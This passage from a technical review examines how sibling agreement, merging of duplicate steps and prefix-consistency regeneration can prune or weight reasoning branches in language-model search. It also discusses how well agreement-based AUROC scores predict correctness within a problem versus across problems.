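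At a redundant prefix, the program keeps the two siblings with the highest value and samples two continuations from each. At other prefixes, it keeps all the siblings and samples the full number of continuations from each, which was four in the main experiments. With four siblings, a redundant prefix therefore produces 4 new steps instead of 16.

Token savings vary widely. In beam search with Llama3.1-8B, guided by token probabilities, the average number of tokens per MATH-500 problem fell from 11,900 to 8,270, and accuracy went from 57.0% to 56.4%. In Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B, tokens on the same set fell by 90%, from 134,470 to 14,120, and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o. Because its internal state isn't available, they used the variance of the reward model's scores instead of the dispersion. This saved between 25% and 48% of tokens, and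 accuracy stayed within one point of the original search.

Pruning sometimes lowered accuracy. When the reward model guided Llama3.1-8B's beam search, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on both GSM8K and MATH-500, but Qwen3-32B gained 7.7 points on StrategyQA. The final answer comes from a majority vote among the surviving chains, so pruning changes both the search and which chains vote. These results don't separate the two effects.

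Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why similar siblings need fewer samples. Let h(a) be the entropy of the model's final answer after it has taken step a, and let R be the largest value that this entropy can have. Suppose the program wants to estimate the average of h over possible next steps to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to draw

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2\min\{L^2U,\; R^2/4\}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{2R}{3\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

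samples, where U is the true dispersion and L limits how much h can change when the embedding changes a little. With four possible answers, R is ln 4, or about 1.39. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, widely dispersed steps may require 18 samples, while nearly identical ones require only 6.

The argument depends on L being small. Two steps that differ in a single digit can have nearly the same embedding but lead to different answers, which makes L large and removes the saving. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the shirt example, if the embeddings barely distinguish $50 from $48, all eight steps look like duplicates. Keeping the two with the highest model ratings in the earlier table would then retain both $48 steps and discard all five correct ones.

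### When varied siblings are a good sign

Before designing their method, Huang and colleagues examined how repetition among continuations relates to final answers in a large beam search on GSM8K, using Llama3.1-8B and 20 continuations per prefix. Most pairs of continuations from the same prefix had a similarity above 0.95. The more alike the continuations were, the fewer distinct final answers they reached, with an average rank correlation of about −0.5. Prefixes with more dispersed continuations also led to more accurate answers.

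Sibling branches can differ because a problem has several sound next steps, not only because the model is hallucinating, so dispersed siblings need not lead to less accurate answers. Variety also helps the search directly. If a good value function is choosing among the siblings, one correct sibling may be enough, and a varied set is more likely to contain one.

The finding compares prefixes with each other, while an agreement score compares steps sampled from the same prefix, so the finding is weaker evidence against agreement scores than it first appears. Suppose one prefix yields the same wrong step four times, and another yields three identical correct steps and one wrong one. The second prefix does better even though its steps vary more, but the step that differs from the others is still the wrong one. So wide disagreement among steps from the same prefix is a poor reason to abandon that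 prefix, even where a step's low agreement with the others is a fair reason to doubt that step.

The evidence for this link with accuracy is a correlation found in one fairly small model on school mathematics. It also relies on comparing steps by their embeddings, and grouping steps by what they assert might give a different result.

In *Slim-SC*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 complete reasoning chains per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained for long reasoning, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Among pairs of chains with a similarity of at least 0.98, both chains were wrong in 45% of pairs, both were right in 30%, and only one was right in 25%. Chains in these pairs were therefore right 42.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a single chain from the same model, so near-identical reasoning was a mild warning sign in this test.

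Hong and colleagues also tried pruning outliers. At each check, this rule found the two least similar passages in different chains and deleted one of the two chains at random. On GPQA Diamond, the model QwQ-32B scored 62.6% with this rule, 64.1% with purely random deletion, and 66.8% with self-consistency and no pruning. On the AIME competition problems, it scored 74.4%, 77.8% and 83.3% respectively. The AIME result for outlier pruning varied by about 8 points between runs, and on a third, easier dataset all the rules came within half a point of each other. Still, outlier pruning did worse than random deletion on all three datasets, which counts against dropping a branch simply because its text resembles the others least.

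### Merging copies without losing the count

When several branches produce the same step, their agreement can be evidence for the step and also a reason not to extend every copy of it. If the model produces the same $50 step five times out of eight, the program can extend one copy and record the count. If it discards the count along with the other copies, it loses the evidence that agreement provided.

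Keeping one step from each shirt group leaves three steps: 50, 48 and 60. If the program then computes agreement from only these three, each scores one third. The entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.10, the maximum for three steps, so a clear majority now looks like complete disagreement. At a prefix where all eight samples matched, a single step would remain, and the program could not distinguish it from a step sampled only once.

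The search program in *Chopping Trees* merges similar steps. After each expansion, it groups siblings with a similarity above 0.75, keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model and deletes the rest. The size of the group doesn't affect which step it keeps. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the program generated 31 steps per MATH500 problem, compared with 214 for the parallel tree search it builds on. Across all the tests, it ran about 2.3 times as fast as that search.

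Accuracy with merging was lower than with the original search in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 2.0 points on average and 5.4 at worst, although the paper reports no systematic loss. The lost counts may not be the reason, since the original search also relied on a reward model. The paper warns that steps with similar text can differ in logic, and that deleting one may remove a route to the right answer.

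*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* describes a search program that merges equivalent steps into one node but keeps all of them as members. The node's score is the maximum, average or minimum of the verifier's scores for its members. When the search returns to the node, it extends the members in order of score. On GSM8K, merging alone reduced the tokens used by a best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring branch, from 2,470 to 880 per problem, while accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%. Averaging over several wordings of a step should also give a steadier score than rating one wording, because the verifier's ratings vary with phrasing. The program could measure agreement by counting a node's members, but the count does not affect the node's score, so five equivalent steps rated 0.6 rank no higher than one step rated 0.6.

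*Slim-SC* removes near-duplicate chains from a vote, where losing counts matters most. It generates complete chains in parallel and waits about a minute before comparing them, since most chains begin by restating the problem. Whenever a passage in one chain is nearly identical to a passage in another, it deletes one of the two chains. One version chooses at random, and the other deletes the chain whose passages are more similar to each other. The usual similarity threshold is 0.98.

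Deleting duplicate chains makes a vote more accurate if wrong chains are duplicated more often than right ones, and less accurate if right chains are. With the DeepSeek model, the random version scored 63.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 63.0% for full self-consistency, and cut the average time per question from 536 to 381 seconds. With QwQ-32B, it scored 65.8%, against 66.8%. Both accuracy differences are within the variation between runs. The high threshold probably limits any loss of accuracy, because many chains that reach the same answer in different words are kept and counted in the vote.

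SEAG is the clearest example of merging that preserves the count. Its tree search extends only the most probable member of each group of siblings, but the group's weight enters the search in two places. The first is the rule for choosing where to go next. From a prefix s, the program picks the group C with the highest value of

$$Q(s,C) + w\,\pi(C\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,C)+1},$$

where π(C | s) is the total probability the model assigned to the members, Q is the current estimate of the group's reward, N counts visits as before, and w sets the weight on exploring. Suppose w = 1, the program has visited the prefix four times and each group once, and the total probabilities equal the shares in the shirt example. With the model's ratings as Q, the $50 group comes to 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.225 and the $48 group to 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, so the $50 group gets the next visit. The influence of π on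 a group's score fades as the program visits that group more often, and the estimated reward takes over.

The program uses group size again when it compares final answers. It multiplies each step's reward by the size of the step's group, adds up the results along each branch, and then adds the totals for all branches that reach the same answer. In the shirt example, the $50 step would contribute 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 and the $48 step 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. With equal weights, they would contribute 0.6 and 0.9, so the wrong $48 step would contribute more.

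The experiments offer only modest support for keeping the counts. Weighting answers by group size raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.0% on GSM8K and from 82.8% to 83.0% on ARC, or by two questions and about one question out of 400, respectively. It also used 13% to 14% fewer model calls, but the two versions had different thresholds for stopping early, so the weighting may not account for all of that reduction. Choosing the next branch by total group probability instead of the probabilities of individual steps raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.2 points.

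SEAG also found that agreement rose with depth. Four sampled steps formed an average of 3.0 groups at the first level of the ARC trees and 1.55 at the fourth. On GSM8K the average fell from 2.31 to 1.81. An agreement score of 0.5 would be fairly high near the root on ARC but low a few steps later, so a single cutoff for the whole tree would be much harder to meet near the root than at deeper levels.

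The case for counts is stronger in theory than in these small tests. The probability that the model reaches answer y from prefix s is

$$P(y\mid s)=\sum_C P(C\mid s)\,P(y\mid C),$$

where P(C | s) is the chance that the next step falls into group C, and P(y | C) is the chance of reaching y from there. The group's share estimates the first factor. If 80% of the continuations from the $50 group end in the right answer, that group contributes 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 to its probability. The program can estimate the 80% by extending one member of the group, as long as the members really are equivalent. It saves the cost of extending the other four, and its estimate of the final vote remains the same on average. Without the share, it would have to treat a step that the model rarely takes as if it were as common as the majority step.

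Counting agreement works only if the program draws the siblings independently from the same prefix with the same settings. PathFinder varies the sampling settings between branches, so its repeats partly reflect which settings it used. If a prompt asks for four different next steps in one call, the model is instructed to avoid repeats, so the counts no longer measure how often it would have taken each step by itself. LATS adds the model's reflections on failed attempts to later prompts, so actions sampled before and after a reflection have different prefixes, and a program should not pool their counts.

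## Testing a branch by regenerating it from the middle

Counting siblings shows how often the model takes a step from a given prefix. A program can also test what comes after the step by cutting a chain partway, having the model write the rest again, and checking whether the model reaches the same answer.

The position of the cut determines what this test measures. If the cut is at the beginning, the model writes a new chain and reaches the same answer as often as that answer occurs among ordinary samples, so the test adds nothing to self-consistency. The model always repeats its answer if the cut is at the end, because it has nothing left to change. A useful cut lies somewhere in between, where the model still reaches most right answers again but fails to repeat many wrong ones.

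### Prefix consistency

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, use this test to weight votes. For each question, their program works as follows:

1. It samples N complete chains and extracts the final answer from each.
2. It cuts each chain after the first 75% of its tokens.
3. It has the model continue once from each cut. The original answer and the new one form a group of two.
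4. It scores each answer by its share of the group. If the two answers match, that answer scores 1. If they differ, each scores ½.
5. It raises every score to a power n, adds up the results over all groups and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose a model samples five chains for the shirt problem, where the right answer is $50:

| Chain | Original answer | Regenerated answer |
|---|---:|---:|
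| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 48 | 48 |
| 4 | 48 | 60 |
| 5 | 48 | 60 |

A plain vote on the original answers picks $48 by three to two. With n = 1, $50 and $48 tie at 2 points each, because $48 gets one point from chain 3 and half a point from each of chains 4 and 5. With n = 3, a score of ½ counts for one eighth, so $48 drops to 1.25 and loses to $50, which still has 2. Setting n = 1 is the same as a plain vote over all ten answers, so only higher powers give extra weight to an answer that recurs when its chain is regenerated. Most of the results below use n = 3.

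### How often right and wrong answers return

Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Mistral AI, all with downloadable weights. The questions came from FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 olympiad-level science problems, and from three mathematics competitions with 30 to 33 problems each. Four of the models wrote 128 chains per problem, and Ministral3-14B wrote 64. Each cell below gives the percentage of right answers that returned, the percentage of wrong answers that returned, and the AUROC:

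| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 / 0.72 | 87.8 / 48.1 / 0.70 | 95.5 / 61.7 / 0.67 | 83.8 / 56.7 / 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 / 0.71 | 78.3 / 29.7 / 0.74 | 87.8 / 42.6 / 0.73 | 82.8 / 39.0 / 0.72 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 / 0.63 | 80.0 / 40.4 / 0.70 | 74.7 / 38.2 / 0.68 | 75.6 / 15.3 / 0.80 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 / 0.54 | 79.3 / 49.6 / 0.65 | 69.5 / 43.2 / 0.63 | 81.2 / 54.7 / 0.63 |
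| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 / 0.65 | 74.5 / 32.0 / 0.71 | 77.3 / 26.1 / 0.76 | 76.2 / 24.4 / 0.76 |

These are averages over the problems for which a model produced both right and wrong chains. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 settings.

The AUROC here compares only chains that answer the same problem, and it can be calculated from the other two numbers. Let $r_C$ be the chance that regeneration reproduces a right answer and $r_W$ the chance that it reproduces a wrong one. With one regeneration, a chain's original answer can score only 1 or ½, so counting ties as half gives an AUROC of $(1 + r_C - r_W)/2$. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the AUROC is (1 + 0.660 − 0.223)/2, or about 0.72.

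In 15 of the 20 settings, prefix consistency had the highest AUROC of the signals compared, which included several measures based on token probabilities and the model's own rating of its answer. With Ministral3-14B, the three main alternatives had AUROCs below 0.5 on every test, so they tended to rank wrong chains above right ones.

The weakest result came from Nemotron2-9B on the science problems. Its right answers reappeared 45.0% of the time and its wrong ones 37.5%, so the test was barely better than chance at telling them apart. Having the model rate its own answer worked better on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.62.

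On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 95.5% of its right answers and 61.7% of its wrong ones. Right chains were only about 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to give the same answer again, so a repeated answer is weak evidence that a chain is right. A changed answer is much stronger evidence that it is wrong, because 38.3% of wrong chains changed their answer and only 4.5% of right chains did. On the science problems, the same model's right chains were about three times as likely as its wrong ones to repeat their answers, but 34.0% of the right chains changed theirs, so a change was weaker evidence of an error than on AIME.

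Regenerated branches generally repeated wrong answers more often in mathematics than in science. Iwase and colleagues suggest that miscalculations may be self-consistent, while gaps in scientific knowledge may produce more varied errors. They didn't test this explanation.

### Earlier and later cuts

Cutting each chain at 75% limits the extra tokens, since the model rewrites only the last quarter. A group used 25% to 34% more tokens than a single chain for four of the models, and 49% to 60% more for Ministral3-14B, whose continuations ran long.

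With GPT-OSS-20B, Iwase and colleagues also tried cuts at 50% and 25%. Earlier cuts lowered both return rates. On AIME, moving the cut from 75% to 25% reduced the rate for right answers from 87.8% to 73.0% and the rate for wrong answers from 42.6% to 17.1%, so the gap widened from 45 to 56 points. On the science problems, the gap narrowed from 41 to 39 points. The earlier cut also lengthened the average AIME continuation from about 3,600 tokens to 8,600. At budgets of a million tokens or more per problem, the 75% cut stayed close to the best setting on the three mathematics tests.

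With a late cut, the first 75% of a chain may already contain the answer, and the model could copy it instead of working it out again. A wrong answer would then return as easily as a right one. The evidence on copying is mixed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a small model reading a finished chain tends to take the answer from the text without retracing the reasoning. But in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), removing the sentences that declare the answer made little or no difference to how much a chain helped the model reading it. When the researchers replaced cues to the right answer with cues to a wrong one, the model followed the wrong cues only about 6% to 8% of the time.

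### When the weighted vote wins

Iwase and colleagues prove a theorem about the simplest case, a question with one right and one wrong answer. Let p be the share of chains that end in the right answer, and w(1) and w(½) the weights for scores of 1 and ½. There are three cases for each group:

- Both answers are right, with probability $p\,r_C$. The right answer gains w(1).
- Both answers are wrong, with probability $(1-p)\,r_W$. The wrong answer gains w(1).
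- The answers differ. Each gains w(½), so the difference between them stays the same.

On average, a group therefore changes the right answer's lead by

$$w(1)\,[\,p\,r_C-(1-p)\,r_W\,].$$

With enough groups, the right answer wins if this is positive, which means that

$$p>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the threshold is 0.223/(0.660 + 0.223), or about 0.25. Under the theorem's assumptions, weighted voting recovers the right answer when more than about 25% of samples give it, while plain voting needs more than 50%. The power n doesn't affect the threshold, because groups with two different answers cancel out.

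The 25% figure is only an illustration, because the theorem applies to a single problem, while 66.0% and 22.3% are averages over many. Iwase and colleagues found that right answers return less often on harder problems, where the right answer is likely to be in the minority. The return rate of wrong answers depends much less on difficulty. If $r_C$ fell to 35% on a hard problem and $r_W$ stayed at 22.3%, the threshold would rise to 39%.

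The restriction to two answers matters even more, because a wrong answer that changes must then become the right one. If 30% of the original answers are right, the rates above would make 74% of the regenerated answers right. In the experiments, however, regenerated answers were about as accurate as the original ones in most settings. If regeneration leaves accuracy unchanged in the two-answer case, then $p\,r_C-(1-p)\,r_W$ equals $2p-1$, and weighted voting needs 50% of the original answers to be right, just as plain voting does.

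The practical gain must therefore come mostly from questions with several wrong answers, where a wrong chain can change to another wrong answer. In the earlier case, a plain vote fails because 30% of samples give the right answer and 40% share one wrong answer. At the same return rates, 19.8% of all groups reproduce the right answer (0.30 × 0.660) and 8.9% reproduce the common wrong one (0.40 × 0.223), so a vote that counts only reproduced answers picks the right answer.

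Iwase and colleagues measured how often the right answer was reproduced in more groups than any single wrong answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, this happened on 64.4% of the science problems that had both right and wrong chains. Across all 20 settings, the rate ranged from 35.6% to 100%. On the problems where it happened, weighting with n = 3 favoured the right answer at least 97.9% of the time in every setting.

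### What the weighting saves

Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needs to achieve 99% of plain voting's eventual improvement over a single chain. Across the 20 settings, weighting with n = 3 needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer.

The savings look large because of the choice of target. On the science problems, plain voting with GPT-OSS-120B achieves 75% of its improvement with about 45,000 tokens per problem, but needs 2.5 million to achieve 99%. Weighting cuts the tokens needed for the 99% target by about 95%, but those needed for the 75% target by only about a third. The 2.5 million tokens also cover more than 700 chains, which the program drew with replacement from the 128 that the model had written.

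At equal budgets, the gains in accuracy were modest. With a million tokens per science problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.7% with weighted voting and 52.3% with plain voting. On the same problems, Nemotron2-9B's signal was weak, and weighting saved no tokens. Weighting also used more tokens than it saved for Nemotron3-30B on AIME, where a single chain was right 90.2% of the time and plain voting reached 96.7%, leaving little room for improvement.

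### rStar: a second model finishes the chain

In an earlier method, a different model does the regenerating. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced rStar, in which one small model writes candidate chains by Monte Carlo tree search. The program splits each chain at a random point between 20% and 80% of its steps and gives the first part to a second small model, which completes it. The program keeps the chain if both models reach the same answer, then picks the surviving chain that did best in the search.

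In one example, the problem is to find abc given a + b = 8, b + c = −3 and a + c = −5. The first model's chain adds the equations to get a + b + c = 0, then finds the correct product, −120. One completion by the second model also reaches −120, which would validate the chain. Another contains an arithmetic mistake and reaches −30, which would reject it. So a correct chain can fail the test because of an error by the second model.

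Here are the results on GSM8K, with Phi3-mini as the second model throughout:

| Model writing the chains | Single chain | Majority vote over the search | rStar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.5% | 27.2% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.5% | 64.6% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.2% | 74.4% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 74.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Phi3-mini | 83.5% | 90.4% | 90.7% |

Comparing the result with majority voting over the same search isolates the effect of the second model, which added almost 37 points for LLaMA2-7B. But anyone with access to both models would have done far better to ask Phi3-mini directly. With a single reasoning chain of its own, Phi3-mini answers 83.5% of these questions correctly, about 20 points more than the two models achieved together. The search by LLaMA2-7B also took an average of 167 model calls and 367,000 tokens per question.

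When the cut comes early, the second model solves most of the problem itself, so keeping the chains that match its answer partly means adopting its answer. Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the second model. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct writing the chains, majority voting scored 88.70%. Using the same model to complete them raised the score only to 88.78%. With other models completing them, the score was 89.52% for LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, 91.13% for Phi3-mini and 92.57% for GPT-4.

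Phi3-mini also gained little from checking its own chains: 0.2 points on GSM8K, nothing on a harder version of the same problems, and 1.8 points on StrategyQA. This suggests that most of rStar's gain came from the second model's ability rather than from regeneration. Prefix consistency also uses only one model, but its results don't contradict this, because plain voting left much less room for improvement on GSM8K than on the science problems.

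A second model may contribute more than its own ability. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with Phi3-mini scored 91.1%, compared with 90.7% for Phi3-mini using the full method by itself, but a difference of 0.4 points is too small to confirm this.

The tree search mattered less once the second model was checking the chains. When LLaMA3-8B wrote 128 independent chains, the check raised accuracy from 67.6% with majority voting to 85.1%. Checking chains from the search instead gave 85.5%.

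### Scoring steps against a known answer

Researchers also regenerate chains to label training data, and there they know the right answer. From the end of step t, a model writes several continuations, called rollouts, each of which runs to a final answer. The score of the step is

$$c_t=\frac{\text{rollouts from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all rollouts from step } t}.$$

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used labels of this type to train a verifier for mathematical steps without human annotation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a larger effort, with about 500,000 questions and eight rollouts from each step. The researchers trained some models on the share of rollouts that succeeded (a soft label) and others on a hard label, which counts a step as correct if any of the eight rollouts succeeds. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024),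 in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, let the user set how many rollouts must succeed.

Testing every step is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to find the first error. The method tests the middle step first. If no rollout from there succeeds, the error is probably in the first half, so the method searches that half next. Otherwise, it searches the second half. For a chain of 16 steps, it needs about 4 tests instead of 16.

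Prefix consistency instead measures how often rollouts return to the chain's own answer. Suppose a chain contains the wrong $48 step from the shirt example. Of eight rollouts from that step, seven end in $48 and one corrects the mistake to reach $50. The step scores 1/8 against the known answer, but 7/8 against the chain's own answer of $48. A program without access to the right answer can compute only the second score, so it cannot distinguish this step from a sound one whose answer returns equally often.

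The labels can be wrong even when the answer is known. A hard label would mark the step above as correct because one rollout succeeded. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the score measures how well the model writing the rollouts can reach the right answer from that step. A strong model may recover from a bad step, and a weak one may fail after a good step. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to complete chains by much smaller models such as Gemma-2B, so their labels depend on the stronger model's ability, much as rStar's results do.

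These scores are unavailable during a search for an unknown answer, but a program can use them indirectly, through a process reward model trained beforehand on questions with known answers.

### Using regeneration to prune

Iwase and colleagues suggest that regeneration could also score partial reasoning during a search, but they tested it only on finished chains. An unfinished branch has no answer to reproduce, so the program must complete it at least twice and compare the completions. The 75% cut is also undefined because the chain's final length is unknown. The program can instead continue from the current end of the branch or go back a fixed number of steps. Either way, it needs reasoning text that it can cut and resume, which many commercial models hide.

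Where the program cuts the branch also determines which step it tests, because everything before the cut stays in place. If it cuts just before the step that gives $48, the model writes new siblings for that step, and the program learns how often the step recurs. If it cuts just after, the completions all start from $48 and will probably agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement shows that the branch leads to a stable answer but doesn't show that its last step was sound.

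The closest evidence on unfinished chains comes from *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026). Wang and Zhu cut each chain at nine points, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, and sampled eight continuations from each cut. Their program stops once enough of the eight agree, typically six or seven, and returns the majority answer. That answer was wrong in 2.2% of the 2,912 cases with high agreement. This is encouraging, but the paper's formula for the agreement score counts correct continuations, not matching ones. Since the paper also lists the stopping rule as needing no known answer, it is unclear how closely the reported error rate applies to a search without one.

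Wang and Zhu also tried adding a phrase that forced the model to answer immediately instead of finishing its reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode on 500 mathematics problems, cutting each chain at 10%. When the model continued freely, at least six of eight continuations were correct for 70% of the problems, but forced answers from the same point were correct for only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight free continuations reached the correct answer, −50, while the forced answer was 50. A search that used forced answers to save tokens would therefore discard many good branches.

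Eight full continuations from a 10% cut use about as many tokens as seven complete chains, if their length is typical. Wang and Zhu report that the version of their method that uses less compute avoids 68% to 73% of the original chain's tokens, but this figure excludes the tokens in the continuations.

Monte Carlo tree search avoids some of this extra computation because its simulation phase already runs each path to an answer. The program can record whether those answers agree without generating more text. The search in rStar does something similar, rewarding steps on paths whose final answers receive a large share of the vote.

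Qi and colleagues also provide evidence that agreement can guide a search. In the search by Hao and colleagues, a step's reward combines an agreement score with the model's own rating of the sub-question. When Qi and colleagues replaced the agreement score with random numbers, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.3% to 49.7%. Replacing the model's rating instead lowered accuracy only to 55.5%. With LLaMA2-7B, both replacements had similarly small effects.

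Pruning also needs stronger evidence than voting does, because other votes can make up for a branch that was wrongly given a low weight, but they can't restore a deleted branch. At GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, a program that dropped every chain whose answer changed after one regeneration would remove 78% of wrong chains but also 34% of right ones. On AIME, it would remove 38% of wrong chains and 4.5% of right ones. A one-in-three chance of deleting a branch is a serious risk when it is the only sound one left in the search.

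Iwase and colleagues describe a related method, by Jindal and colleagues, that does prune early. It groups chains by their first 256 tokens and continues only the largest group. In some cases this used up to 60% fewer tokens at the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, however, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, because the largest group may not contain the right answer.

As with sibling agreement, a single cutoff would be too strict near the root. On HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced 78.3% of its right answers when it regenerated from 75% of the way through its reasoning, but only 60.2% from 25%, so a program would have to measure return rates separately at each depth. Until someone has done that in a working search, it is safer to regenerate late, on the few branches that survive, and to lower a branch's weight instead of deleting it.

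## How well agreement predicts correctness

Pruning by agreement depends on three claims, some much better supported than others. The first is that agreement predicts which final answers are correct. Researchers have tested this directly many times, and it usually holds, though mostly in comparisons between different questions. The second is that agreement among sampled steps predicts which steps are correct. There is little evidence for this, and most of it is indirect. The third is that pruning by agreement improves a search using the same amount of compute. Few experiments isolate that effect, and their results conflict.

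### Testing the signal

A direct test on steps has four parts:

1. Choose prefixes in which every step so far is correct.
2. Sample siblings from each prefix, using the model, prompt and temperature that the search will use.
3. Label each sibling as correct or wrong without looking at its agreement score.
4. Compute the scores and count how often a correct sibling scores higher than a wrong one.

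A step that follows logically from an earlier mistake is hard to label. *InfoDensity* (2026) compares a model's entropy on correct and incorrect steps in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions whose steps people have labelled. It discards everything after the first wrong step in each faulty solution.

Labelling steps by rollouts instead of by hand saves work but adds noise. If the model succeeds from a step exactly half the time, at least three of four rollouts will succeed 31% of the time. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) took 148 points in partial solutions from which one, two or three of four rollouts had succeeded, and ran four more from each. Over all eight rollouts, 55 points had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and the remaining 55 had three to five. For steps in that middle range, the label depends on the success threshold the tester chooses.

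In the shirt example, the five correct steps have an agreement score of 0.625 and the wrong ones have 0.25 or 0.125, so the AUROC is 1. Suppose the model had instead given $48 five times, $50 twice and $60 once. The two correct $50 steps would outscore only the $60 step, in 2 of 12 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.17. When all the correct siblings form one group, agreement ranks them above every wrong one if that group is the largest. If a wrong group is larger, the ranking can be worse than random. A test therefore needs many prefixes, including ones where the most common step is wrong.

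### Within one problem and across problems

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example of how a test that mixes problems can mislead. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, nine answers are correct and all ten get a score of 1. On the hard question, one answer is correct and all ten get a score of 0. Counting ties as half, the comparisons between correct and wrong answers come out as follows:

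| Answers compared | Pairs | Correct answer ranked higher | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Within the easy question | 9 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Within the hard question | 9 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Between the two questions | 82 | 81 | 0.99 |
| All pairs together | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The pooled AUROC of 0.90 looks strong, but the score is useless for choosing among answers to either question. It only distinguishes the easy question from the hard one. Bulut writes the relationship as

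$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. Here λ is 0.18. Many studies grade only one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so their AUROC contains no information about separation within a problem.

Any number that describes a whole set of siblings at a prefix, such as the largest-group share, the semantic entropy or the mean pairwise dispersion, is the same for every sibling, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Such numbers can help a program decide whether a question needs a search, but to choose which sibling to drop, the program needs a score that differs between siblings, such as each step's own agreement score.

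Easy problems tend to produce agreement. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found a correlation between difficulty and semantic entropy of 0.44 among correctly answered items and 0.14 among incorrectly answered ones. Hard problems therefore tend to produce more varied samples even when the model answers correctly, so a single cutoff for all problems would flag correct answers to hard problems most often.

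Difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut analysed 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. This score doesn't depend on the solution itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496.

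These analyses concern probes, but the same arithmetic applies to any signal. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in measures of token certainty, which show how strongly a model favours its most likely next tokens. They tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying which questions a model tends to answer correctly than which answers to a single question were correct. With GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to chance at identifying the correct answers to a single question.

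Some signals still predict correctness when the questions are equally difficult. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions of equal difficulty, across nine benchmarks and four models, and found that the confidence the models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.74.

A problem on which every sample is wrong contributes no pairs to within-problem AUROC, so the measure leaves out cases where all the samples repeat one error. Testers should report how many problems are excluded for this reason. Samples from the same problem tend to resemble each other, so Bulut calculates margins of error by resampling whole problems instead of single solutions.

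### Final answers and facts

In the 2024 *Nature* study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Each question contributed one graded answer and one entropy value, so every comparison was between questions. The result supports using semantic entropy to decide which answers to distrust, which was the study's purpose, but the study didn't test whether it helps choose among several answers to the same question.

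*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence signals of all kinds usually have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% with an AUROC of 0.71 meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. That share fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

Some published figures also depend on how researchers graded the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Many studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3. With Mistral-7B, answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below that cutoff whether or not they were true. This inflates the measured performance of any detector that gives long answers a high hallucination score. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times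 raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964, although the factual content stayed the same.

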